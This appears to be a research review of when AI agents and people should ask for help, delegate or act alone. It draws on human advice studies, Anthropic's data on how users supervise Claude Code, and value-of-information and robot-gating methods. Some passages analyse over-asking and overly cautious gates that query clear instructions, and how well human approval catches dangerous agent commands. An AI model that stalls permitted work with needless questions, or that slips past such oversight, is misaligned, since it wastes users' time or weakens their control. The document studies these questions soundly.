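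This success depended on the hint. Without it, the model made the best choice about 84% of the time on the two data sets tested. It made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. At most of the cost ratios, any figure in that range leads to the same decision. The model should act if a mistake is twice as bad as a question, and hand over the case if a mistake is at least 8 times as bad. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75% and the true accuracy matters more, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. A deployed agent rarely gets such a hint, so it would need a reliable estimate of its own accuracy before this training could help much.

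## Do people ask and delegate as the model predicts?

People mostly respond to accuracy in the direction the model predicts, but too weakly. They undervalue good sources and often misjudge when they need help. The evidence on stakes is mixed, and in one experiment people used the more accurate source less often when a mistake would be more serious.

In the experiments, the person usually decides whether to get help. So p is the person's own accuracy, h is the accuracy of the source they can consult, and L is what they lose by being wrong.

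### Paying for better information

Suppose someone wins $10 for picking the right one of two equally likely options. Without help, p is 0.5, so a tip is worth (h − 0.5) × $10. A tip that is right 60% of the time is worth $1, and one that is right 90% of the time is worth $4.

*Belief updating and the demand for information* (Ambuehl and Li, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment on how people value imperfect information. Participants reacted too little when a signal became more informative, so they undervalued the best signals. Some consistently updated their beliefs more than others in response to the same information.

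In the folder example, this would make the ask rate change too little with the reviewer's reliability. The agent should ask about 15% of folders when the reviewer is right 85% of the time, and 65% when the reviewer is right 95% of the time. If the agent registered only half of the difference in reliability and treated the reviewers as 87.5% and 92.5% reliable, it would ask about 28% and 53%. The mistake adds only about 0.2 minutes to the average loss in each case, because it affects folders where asking and acting are almost equally good.

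Ambuehl and Li also found that people disproportionately prefer information that might make them certain. For example, suppose someone can buy one of two tips about options A and B. The first is right 75% of the time, whichever option is correct. The second comes from a person who names B half the time when B is correct, and otherwise says nothing. A buyer who guesses A after silence will also be right 75% of the time, so both tips are worth $2.50. Their result suggests that people would pay more for the second, because it sometimes shows for certain that B is correct. Ambuehl and Li attribute both biases mainly to how people update their beliefs.

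People may also want information for its own sake. Golman and Loewenstein (2018) assume that people get pleasure or discomfort from thinking about what they believe. A person might then seek an answer that can't change what they do, which the basic model treats as worthless, or avoid an answer that could change it.

In *How Is Information Valued?*, Hoffman (2016) asked business experts to guess the price and quality of real websites and paid them for correct answers. The experts could pay for a noisy signal of the correct answer. According to *How is Information (Under-) Valued?*, an earlier version of the paper, the guesses resembled ones the experts made in their work.

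The value of a signal should fall as the buyer's own accuracy rises. If a right answer earns $10 and the signal is right 80% of the time, someone who is right 55% of the time should pay up to $2.50 for it, and someone right 75% of the time up to $0.50. Hoffman found that the experts' demand depended much less on accuracy than it should have. They paid too little for valuable signals and too much for signals of little value.

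Poor self-knowledge could produce this pattern. If both people in the example thought they were right 65% of the time, each would pay up to $1.50, which is $1 too little for the first and $1 too much for the second. Equal overconfidence alone wouldn't produce the pattern, because everyone would then pay too little.

### Taking advice

Once people have advice, they tend to give it too little weight. Soll and Larrick (2009) report that people typically move their own estimate about 30% of the way towards an adviser's. If the two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, moving halfway is best.

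That bias does little harm when the adviser is no better than the person. Moving 30% of the way reduces the average squared error by 42%, compared with 50% for moving halfway. But if the adviser's errors are typically half as large as the person's, moving 80% of the way is best and reduces the average squared error by 80%, while moving 30% reduces it by only 49%. Reacting too little to an adviser's quality therefore does the most harm when the adviser is much better than the person.

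People take quality into account to some extent. In *Taking advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997), people received low, medium or high training on a judgment task and then had access to advice. They took more advice from advisers with more experience than themselves, and the amount depended on the gap in experience. That gap plays a role similar to h − p in the basic model.

But even experienced people took some advice from novices. Harvey and Fischer interpret this as reluctance to reject help completely. Taking the advice could also be sensible, since a less accurate adviser can improve an estimate by making different mistakes. Harvey and Fischer also say that people take advice to share responsibility, a motive the basic model leaves out. A person who will take the blame for a mistake may ask a colleague even when the colleague is unlikely to know more.

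The best-known result on task difficulty is hard to rely on. In two 2007 studies, Francesca Gino and Don Moore reported that people gave advice too much weight on difficult tasks and too little on easy ones, whether the advice came automatically or they had to seek it out. One of the tasks was to guess people's weight from photographs. This result would partly support the model, since people should seek more help when p is low, but not overuse it.

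However, Moore is now unsure what to think about the claims in *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice*. On Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Gino report who collected the data, he writes that he believes Gino collected, entered and analysed the data, and that a replication failed to confirm the results. He never had access to the raw data. The paper therefore gives little support to the claim that people rely too much on advice when a task is hard.

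### Knowing when to hand over

Even someone who values help correctly has to recognise which cases need it. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* by letting people hand images to an AI system and the AI hand images to people.

The working-paper version, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), describes the design of the two main studies, which had 902 participants in total. The researchers chose 100 pictures of everyday objects and animals. For each picture, participants saw ten categories with example pictures, and only one category was correct. The AI was an image classifier that gave each category a score, which the researchers could read as the probability that the category was correct. They chose this task because people can do it without training.

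On its own, the AI was more accurate than the people. Its results improved when it handed images to people, even when those people performed poorly. When people chose which images to hand to the AI, they gained nothing from working with it.

Fügener and colleagues also taught people to answer when certain and delegate when uncertain. People applied this rule consistently, but their results improved only slightly because they couldn't tell which of their answers were right. The researchers rule out a general dislike of algorithms as the explanation, since participants seemed willing to use the AI.

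For example, suppose a person can classify 70 of 100 images correctly and the AI has an 80% chance of being right on each image. If the person knows exactly which 30 they would get wrong and hands those over, the pair gets 70 + 24 = 94 right. If the person is no better than chance at spotting their mistakes and hands over 30 images, the pair gets only 49 + 24 = 73 right. In both cases, the person follows the rule and delegates equally often. The pair does better than the AI alone only if the person is right on more than 80% of the images they keep.

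The AI could gain even from less accurate people because all that matters is who does better on the images it hands over.

The rule that Fügener and colleagues taught leaves out the AI's accuracy. This does no harm if "uncertain" means that the person has no idea, because delegating such a case can't make the result worse. Otherwise, like any rule based on confidence alone, it can send cases to whichever of the person and the AI is less accurate.

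The result supports letting the AI decide when to ask, at least when its scores predict its mistakes well and people do better on the cases it hands over. In Xu and colleagues' study, people did not do better on those cases.

### Choosing the worse source when the consequences are graver

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) found that people were less keen to use the more accurate of two sources when the stakes were higher. Higher stakes should have made them keener to use it.

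Researchers asked 143 students at a German university to each imagine running a business that provided one of six services, and to choose whether an algorithm or human experts should carry it out. The algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Students received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded, which the researchers decided by drawing a card from a pack with the stated odds.

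| Service | Average seriousness (0 to 10) | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.4 | 54% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 45% |
| Choosing recipes | 7.9 | 61% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.3 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 76% |

About 51% of students chose the algorithm for the three most serious services, compared with 71% for the other three. Each additional point of perceived seriousness lowered the probability of choosing the algorithm by 3.9 percentage points. Filiz and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought people would think harder about the odds in serious cases.

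A fixed dislike of algorithms can't explain why people move towards the experts as stakes rise. Suppose using an algorithm feels as bad as losing €1. Because the algorithm is 10 percentage points more likely to succeed, a person with this dislike should choose it whenever success is worth more than €10. The shift requires a dislike that grows faster than the value of the algorithm's extra accuracy.

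But the students' own stakes never changed. Choosing the experts reduced a student's expected payment by €0.40 whatever the service, so based on money alone, the model predicts that students would choose the experts equally often for every service. The experiment shows that imagined consequences can affect people's choices, but it doesn't test what people do when they have more to lose themselves. A cleaner test would keep the service the same and raise the prize from €4 to €40.

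The services also differed in ways other than seriousness. People may want someone they can hold responsible for a prison sentence or a diagnosis, or may not believe that an algorithm is better at such work. Each group had about 70 students, so the 20-point difference is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

Other experiments didn't find that aversion to algorithms grows with the stakes. Filiz and colleagues describe a study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova in which people read about an algorithm's mistakes, such as wrongly denying someone a job or a loan. The size of the consequences had no effect on aversion to the algorithm. However, the participants weren't paid for good decisions or told that the algorithm was the more reliable option. In *Raising the Stakes*, described earlier, people with more at stake tended to follow an AI system's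 wrong advice more often.

These results matter for agents because users may want a human to decide the most serious cases even when the human is less accurate. Following that preference would mean using the less accurate decision-maker where mistakes do the most harm, but an agent designed only to minimise expected loss would disappoint these users.

### How users supervise a coding agent

The experiments above lasted minutes or hours, and few of the participants had worked with the source before. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used an agent, Claude Code, over months, from late 2025 to early 2026, when users still had to approve each action by default.

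People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.

Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong.

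The move away from approving each action fits two of the model's predictions. Users should want the agent to ask less when they come to think it is more accurate, and when they discover how much time the prompts take.

Watching and interrupting can also be better than approving everything, even if the agent hasn't improved. Suppose a task has 100 actions and one of them is a mistake that will waste an hour unless the user stops it. Approving every action at 8 seconds each, the speed of the participants in Yan's study, takes about 13 minutes, while watching the agent's progress takes 3 minutes. Approving everything is worthwhile only if it makes the user at least 17 percentage points more likely to catch the mistake. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands when approving actions, and at that rate watching would be better even if it caught nothing.

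Interrupting an agent works only if its mistake can still be fixed when someone notices it. Anthropic estimated that just 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude, were irreversible. For those actions, asking for approval beforehand is more useful than letting someone interrupt afterwards.

The higher interruption rate is weaker evidence of careful supervision than it looks. Only 32% of interruptions were to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because the user already had enough help. The rate could also rise without users becoming more watchful, because experienced users let each turn run longer. A user with a 0.5% chance of interrupting after any action will interrupt about 5% of turns with 10 actions and 9% of turns with 19.

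### When the agent asks the user

Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to the report's main findings, which Kostov reposted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*.

The model predicts more questions on complex tasks if those tasks lower p. But complex tasks also tend to have more missing details, and perhaps higher stakes, so we can't tell from the increase which of these the agent responded to. In a later post on building trustworthy agents, Anthropic explains that it trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of making assumptions. The agent may therefore have learned to recognise ambiguity but not to weigh the value of a question against the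 user's time.

Most of the stops resemble information questions more than approval requests. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of them, to gather test results or diagnostics in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get missing credentials or access in 12%. It stopped for approval or confirmation in only 11%. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it stops.

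On the public API, by contrast, human involvement fell as tasks became more complex. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. The basic model predicts more involvement in complex tasks if they have more mistakes and each check takes the same time and works equally well. But checking each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and Anthropic suggests that complex tasks may also come from more experienced users. These percentages are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none.

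The API data also give a rough measure of stakes. Anthropic had Claude score actions for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 and 7.6. Few groups scored high on both, which fits the prediction that people keep more control when more is at stake. But the vast majority of actions were low-risk, so few groups could have scored high on both anyway. Some groups did score high on both, such as hiding code that steals access keys (6.0 and 8.0), though Anthropic thinks many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

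### Why usage data can't explain the change

The rise in auto-approval from 20% to 40% looks like people learning to trust the agent, but it could also happen if cautious users leave and the rest behave as before.

Suppose 20 of 100 new users are trusting and auto-approve 60% of their sessions, while the other 80 are cautious and auto-approve 10%. The overall rate is 20%. If all the trusting users stay but only 13 of the cautious ones do, the rate among those who remain is about 40%.

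Selection of this kind is likely to be strong here. Anthropic compared only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These people probably differed from other users from the start.

A change in tasks could have the same effect. Suppose everyone auto-approves 10% of sessions on important code and 50% of sessions on throwaway projects. If throwaway projects grow from a quarter of sessions to three-quarters, the auto-approval rate rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody treats either kind of work differently. Conversely, Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would explain some of their extra interruptions.

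Anthropic's internal figures have similar problems. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, as the model predicts for a more competent agent. But the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the interventions are averaged over sessions. Anthropic's engineers and researchers also reported in a survey that they were using Claude more and producing considerably more work with it, so later sessions may have involved different tasks from earlier ones.

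Following the same people over time would remove the effect of users leaving, but it would still mix learning with changes in the agent, because a person's 750th session comes later than their first and may use a better model. Randomly assigning some new users to start with auto-approval and others with manual approval would show how much the default setting matters. To measure learning, researchers would need to give new and experienced users the same tasks with the same version of the agent, and compare each person's early and late choices.

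## Do agents built on the calculation decide better?

Many models ignore the costs stated in their instructions, so some researchers have a program calculate whether to ask. The language model supplies the probabilities, and the program compares the expected losses. In tests, this has often worked better than letting the model decide, but simpler rules have sometimes worked as well.

### Working out what a question is worth

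Dong and colleagues use a language model for the first four steps of their method and arithmetic for the last:

1. The model gives a probability to each candidate goal or fact, such as each disease a patient might have.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers.
3. It predicts how someone with each disease would answer, which gives the probability of each answer.
4. It estimates the disease probabilities again as if it had received each answer.
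5. The program calculates each question's value, minus the penalty for asking, as described in the first section.

Suppose a patient has disease A, B or C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A right diagnosis earns 10 points, so guessing A now scores 5 on average. One question gets a "yes" from every patient with A and from nobody else. Half the time the answer is "yes", and the diagnosis is certain and scores 10. Otherwise the best guess is B, which has a 60% chance of being right and scores 6 on average. The overall average is 8, so the question adds 3 points, or 2.95 after a penalty of 0.05 for asking.

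Another question gets a "yes" from 60% of patients with A and 40% of the others. The answer changes the probability of A to 60% or 40%, but A is still the best guess either way, so the information is worth nothing on its own.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, and shopping from a vague request. They compared it with a tuned confidence threshold, a fixed number of questions, never asking, and letting the model decide whether to ask. The table shows average scores with GPT-4.1 after subtracting the penalty for questions. The first task's scores equal the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis.

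| Task | Penalty per question | Value-of-information method | Best confidence threshold | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diseases | 0.01 | 14.1 | 11.5 | 14.4 |
| Animals and diseases | 0.05 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Flights | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Flights | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Shopping | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Shopping | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The method did best on flights and made almost no difference to shopping. Its practical advantage is that nobody has to tune it for each task and penalty.

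The paper's headline gain of 1.36 points comes from the animal and disease games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, at a penalty of 0.05. The method scored 5.01, always asking five questions scored 3.65, and the best confidence threshold scored 3.64. But in another table, for what appears to be the same test, the method scored 4.05 and letting the model decide scored 3.79, a gap of 0.26.

The method also did worse than the alternatives when the penalty for asking was higher, scoring 0.90 below the best alternative at a penalty of 0.10 and 0.96 below never asking at 0.20. With accurate probabilities, it couldn't do worse on average than never asking, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The model must therefore have overestimated the gain from some questions.

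*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version on eight models handling customer-service requests from simulated users. Another model scored how hard each question was to read and whether the agent could have avoided it. The attention cost was the sum of these scores and the number of questions.

| Method | Task reward | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on questions | 49.4 | 29.5 |
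| Adapted value-of-information rule | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| At most one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| Same limit, with a check against earlier answers | 43.9 | 12.0 |

The adapted rule lowered the reward without saving any attention, while a simple limit on questions cut attention use by more than half and lowered the reward by about a tenth. However, the adapted rule measured how much an answer would reveal about the user's needs, not how much it would improve the agent's choice, so it would give a positive value to the second disease question above. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the full method.

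Information gain can still help in training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), Deng, Li and colleagues trained a small model to ask questions that raised the probability assigned to the user's true goal. This increased agents' success rate by 3.7%.

### Execute, ask or refuse

Derner's robot gate, CATWAY, also lets the robot refuse. The operator fills in a table of losses for each action and each kind of instruction. These are the values in the main tests:

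| | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The gate multiplies each loss by the probability of that kind of instruction, adds up each row and picks the action with the lowest total. With these losses, the robot should execute only if

P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(impossible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

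The multiplier 18 is the loss from executing an unsafe instruction (20) minus the loss from asking about it (2). If the loss from executing rises to u, the multiplier becomes u − 2.

Suppose an instruction has a 94% chance of being clear, 3% of being ambiguous, 1% of being impossible and 2% of being unsafe. The right-hand side is 0.53, so the robot should execute. If the loss from an unsafe action rises to 50, the right-hand side becomes 1.13 and the robot should ask. The robot switches to asking when that loss reaches about 40, even though the instruction is no more likely to be unsafe.

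CATWAY calculates the probabilities from a language model's ten votes on the type of instruction and its ratings of ambiguity, impossibility and risk. Derner fitted the formula for combining them on 432 labelled household instructions. He then tested it unchanged on other household instructions, on instructions for two new robots, and on TRUST-NAV, a set of smart-home instructions by other researchers. The tests used three small models, each with and without a short reasoning step.

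| Method | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Rule like KnowNo's, using only the votes | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Prompt that states the losses | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Prompt that doesn't state them | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

These are average losses per instruction. In all six model set-ups, CATWAY was significantly better on household instructions than the prompt that states the losses, but on each of the other sets it was significantly better in only two of the six. It also needs eleven answers from the model per decision instead of one. Outside the household set, it was no better than the KnowNo-style rule.

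CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any model. With the prompt that states the losses, models executed unsafe instructions in only five of 852 decisions, so the difference is too small to show that CATWAY is safer. Because CATWAY is cautious, it executed only 72% of clear household instructions without asking, compared with 92% for the plain prompt. No robot moved in any of these tests, and an AI assistant drafted the instructions for the new robots.

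A correct rule can still lead to bad decisions if the estimate of p is poor, as happened with a simpler gate that used only the votes. On the household test, 38 of 199 unanimous "clear" votes from Gemma 4 without reasoning were wrong, so asking about all of them made some sense for a gate fitted on similar instructions. For the new robots, all 42 unanimous "clear" votes were right, but the gate still asked every time. Its average loss was 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the plain prompt.

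### Setting a limit on missed help

A developer who can't quantify the burden of a question can set a limit on missed help instead. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) defines missed help as the share of cases where help would have improved the result but the agent acted alone. Its program keeps this share below the limit while asking as rarely as possible. The paper proves that the best policy is to ask whenever the probability that help would improve the result exceeds some threshold.

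Choosing this limit amounts to choosing the stakes. In the folder example, with h = 0.95, c = 2 and p spread evenly between 0.80 and 1, the basic rule misses 56% of useful help at L = 20, 12% at L = 100 and 7% at L = 1,000, so one limit won't suit both trivial and serious decisions. These figures assume that the reviewer is equally reliable whether or not the agent is wrong. The limit also doesn't account for help that turns a right answer into a wrong one, so it works best with reliable helpers.

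The program finds out whether help was useful only when it asks, so it also asks about a small random share of the cases it would otherwise leave to the agent. If that share is 5%, each of these randomly chosen cases counts as 20 in the program's estimate of how much help it is missing. The program lowers its threshold when it is missing more help than the limit allows and raises it when it is missing less. Kiyani and colleagues prove that missed help stays close to the limit in the long run, whatever the pattern of cases.

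They tested the program on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics, with three older models. They set the limit to the share of useful help each model missed when deciding for itself. A version that learned from the text of each case asked less often than the model did in all 12 combinations of model and task. A version that used only the model's confidence sometimes asked much more often. In the mathematics task, a stronger AI system gave the help, so the results don't show how the program would perform with tired or careless people.

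### Do agents find the facts that matter?

The calculation is useful only if the agent considers the right questions. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a test with 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. An operator knows facts missing from the agent's records, and software works out how much each fact matters to the plan.

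In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. An agent that understands the problem should ask about Vehicle 1's return time more often than Vehicle 2's.

Four models chose their own questions and then submitted a plan. A loss of 0 means the plan was the best possible, and a loss of 1 means it was impossible to carry out or extremely poor.

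| Model | Loss when told everything | Loss when it had to ask | Learned facts that mattered | Learned similar facts that didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.03 | 0.60 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.06 | 0.80 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.26 | 0.82 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.17 | 0.98 | 3% | 0% |

Most of the loss came from missing facts, not from an inability to plan. Asking more questions wasn't enough to fix this. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of similar facts that didn't.

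None of these agents calculated the value of a question, so the results show how much agents could improve but not whether the calculation would improve them. Tang and colleagues suggest using the planning software to rank questions but haven't tested this. Ranking facts one at a time could also miss facts that matter only in combination with others. In the ride task, a 25-minute limit on each ride has no effect on its own but matters once the agent knows the other facts, so Dong and colleagues' method would initially give a question about the limit no value. Howard's bidding example revealed the same weakness.

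Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator. Of their replies to wrong plans, 43% left out the fact needed to correct the plan, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. The final plans were about equally workable in both cases, but tests with simulated users may still overstate how much an agent learns from each answer.

### What to measure first

A developer needs to measure at least four things before trusting a rule of this kind:

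- **Agent competence, p, for each type of case.** Someone has to check a random sample of the agent's choices, including those it made alone. If the agent is right about 93% of the time, estimating this to within 3 percentage points takes about 280 checks per type.
- **Human reliability, h, on the cases the agent sends.** The reviewer's average over all cases can be misleading. Someone should also check rejected requests, to find out how often the reviewer blocks a right action.
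- **The catch rate, d.** Planted errors measure this directly, but a small number gives only a rough answer. If a reviewer catches 24 of 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%.
- **The stakes, L.** Repair times and the share of mistakes that people notice in time give an estimate.

These measurements also take time. Wang and colleagues note that a system that updates its estimates while it works must trade off learning against acting on what it already knows.

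When the stakes are high, an error in h matters far more than an error in L. Suppose that in the folder example L is really 1,000 and the reviewer checks every request. The table shows what happens if the agent uses the wrong value for one input.

| Agent's mistake | Ask rate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 45.2 |
| Believes L is 500 | 73% | 45.3 |
| Believes L is 100 | 65% | 46.1 |
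| Believes h is 0.90 | 49% | 51.5 |
| Believes h is 0.99 | 94% | 49.2 |

Underestimating the stakes, L, by a factor of ten adds less than 1 minute to the average loss, while underestimating h by 5 percentage points adds about 6 minutes. The error in L matters so little because c/L is already tiny at high stakes.

An error in r, the share of requests approved without checking, can be just as serious. If r is fixed, moderate errors do little harm at high stakes. But if r is 0.8 times the ask rate, as in the earlier example of limited attention, the best ask rate is 44%. An agent that assumes the reviewer checks every request asks on 74% of decisions, which adds about 8 minutes to the average loss. An agent that allows for the reviewer's limited attention but believes L is 100 asks on 37%, which adds less than 1 minute.

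Measuring the stakes carefully matters more when they are low. If L is 20, the agent should ask on 25% of decisions, but if it believes L is 40, it will ask on 50%.
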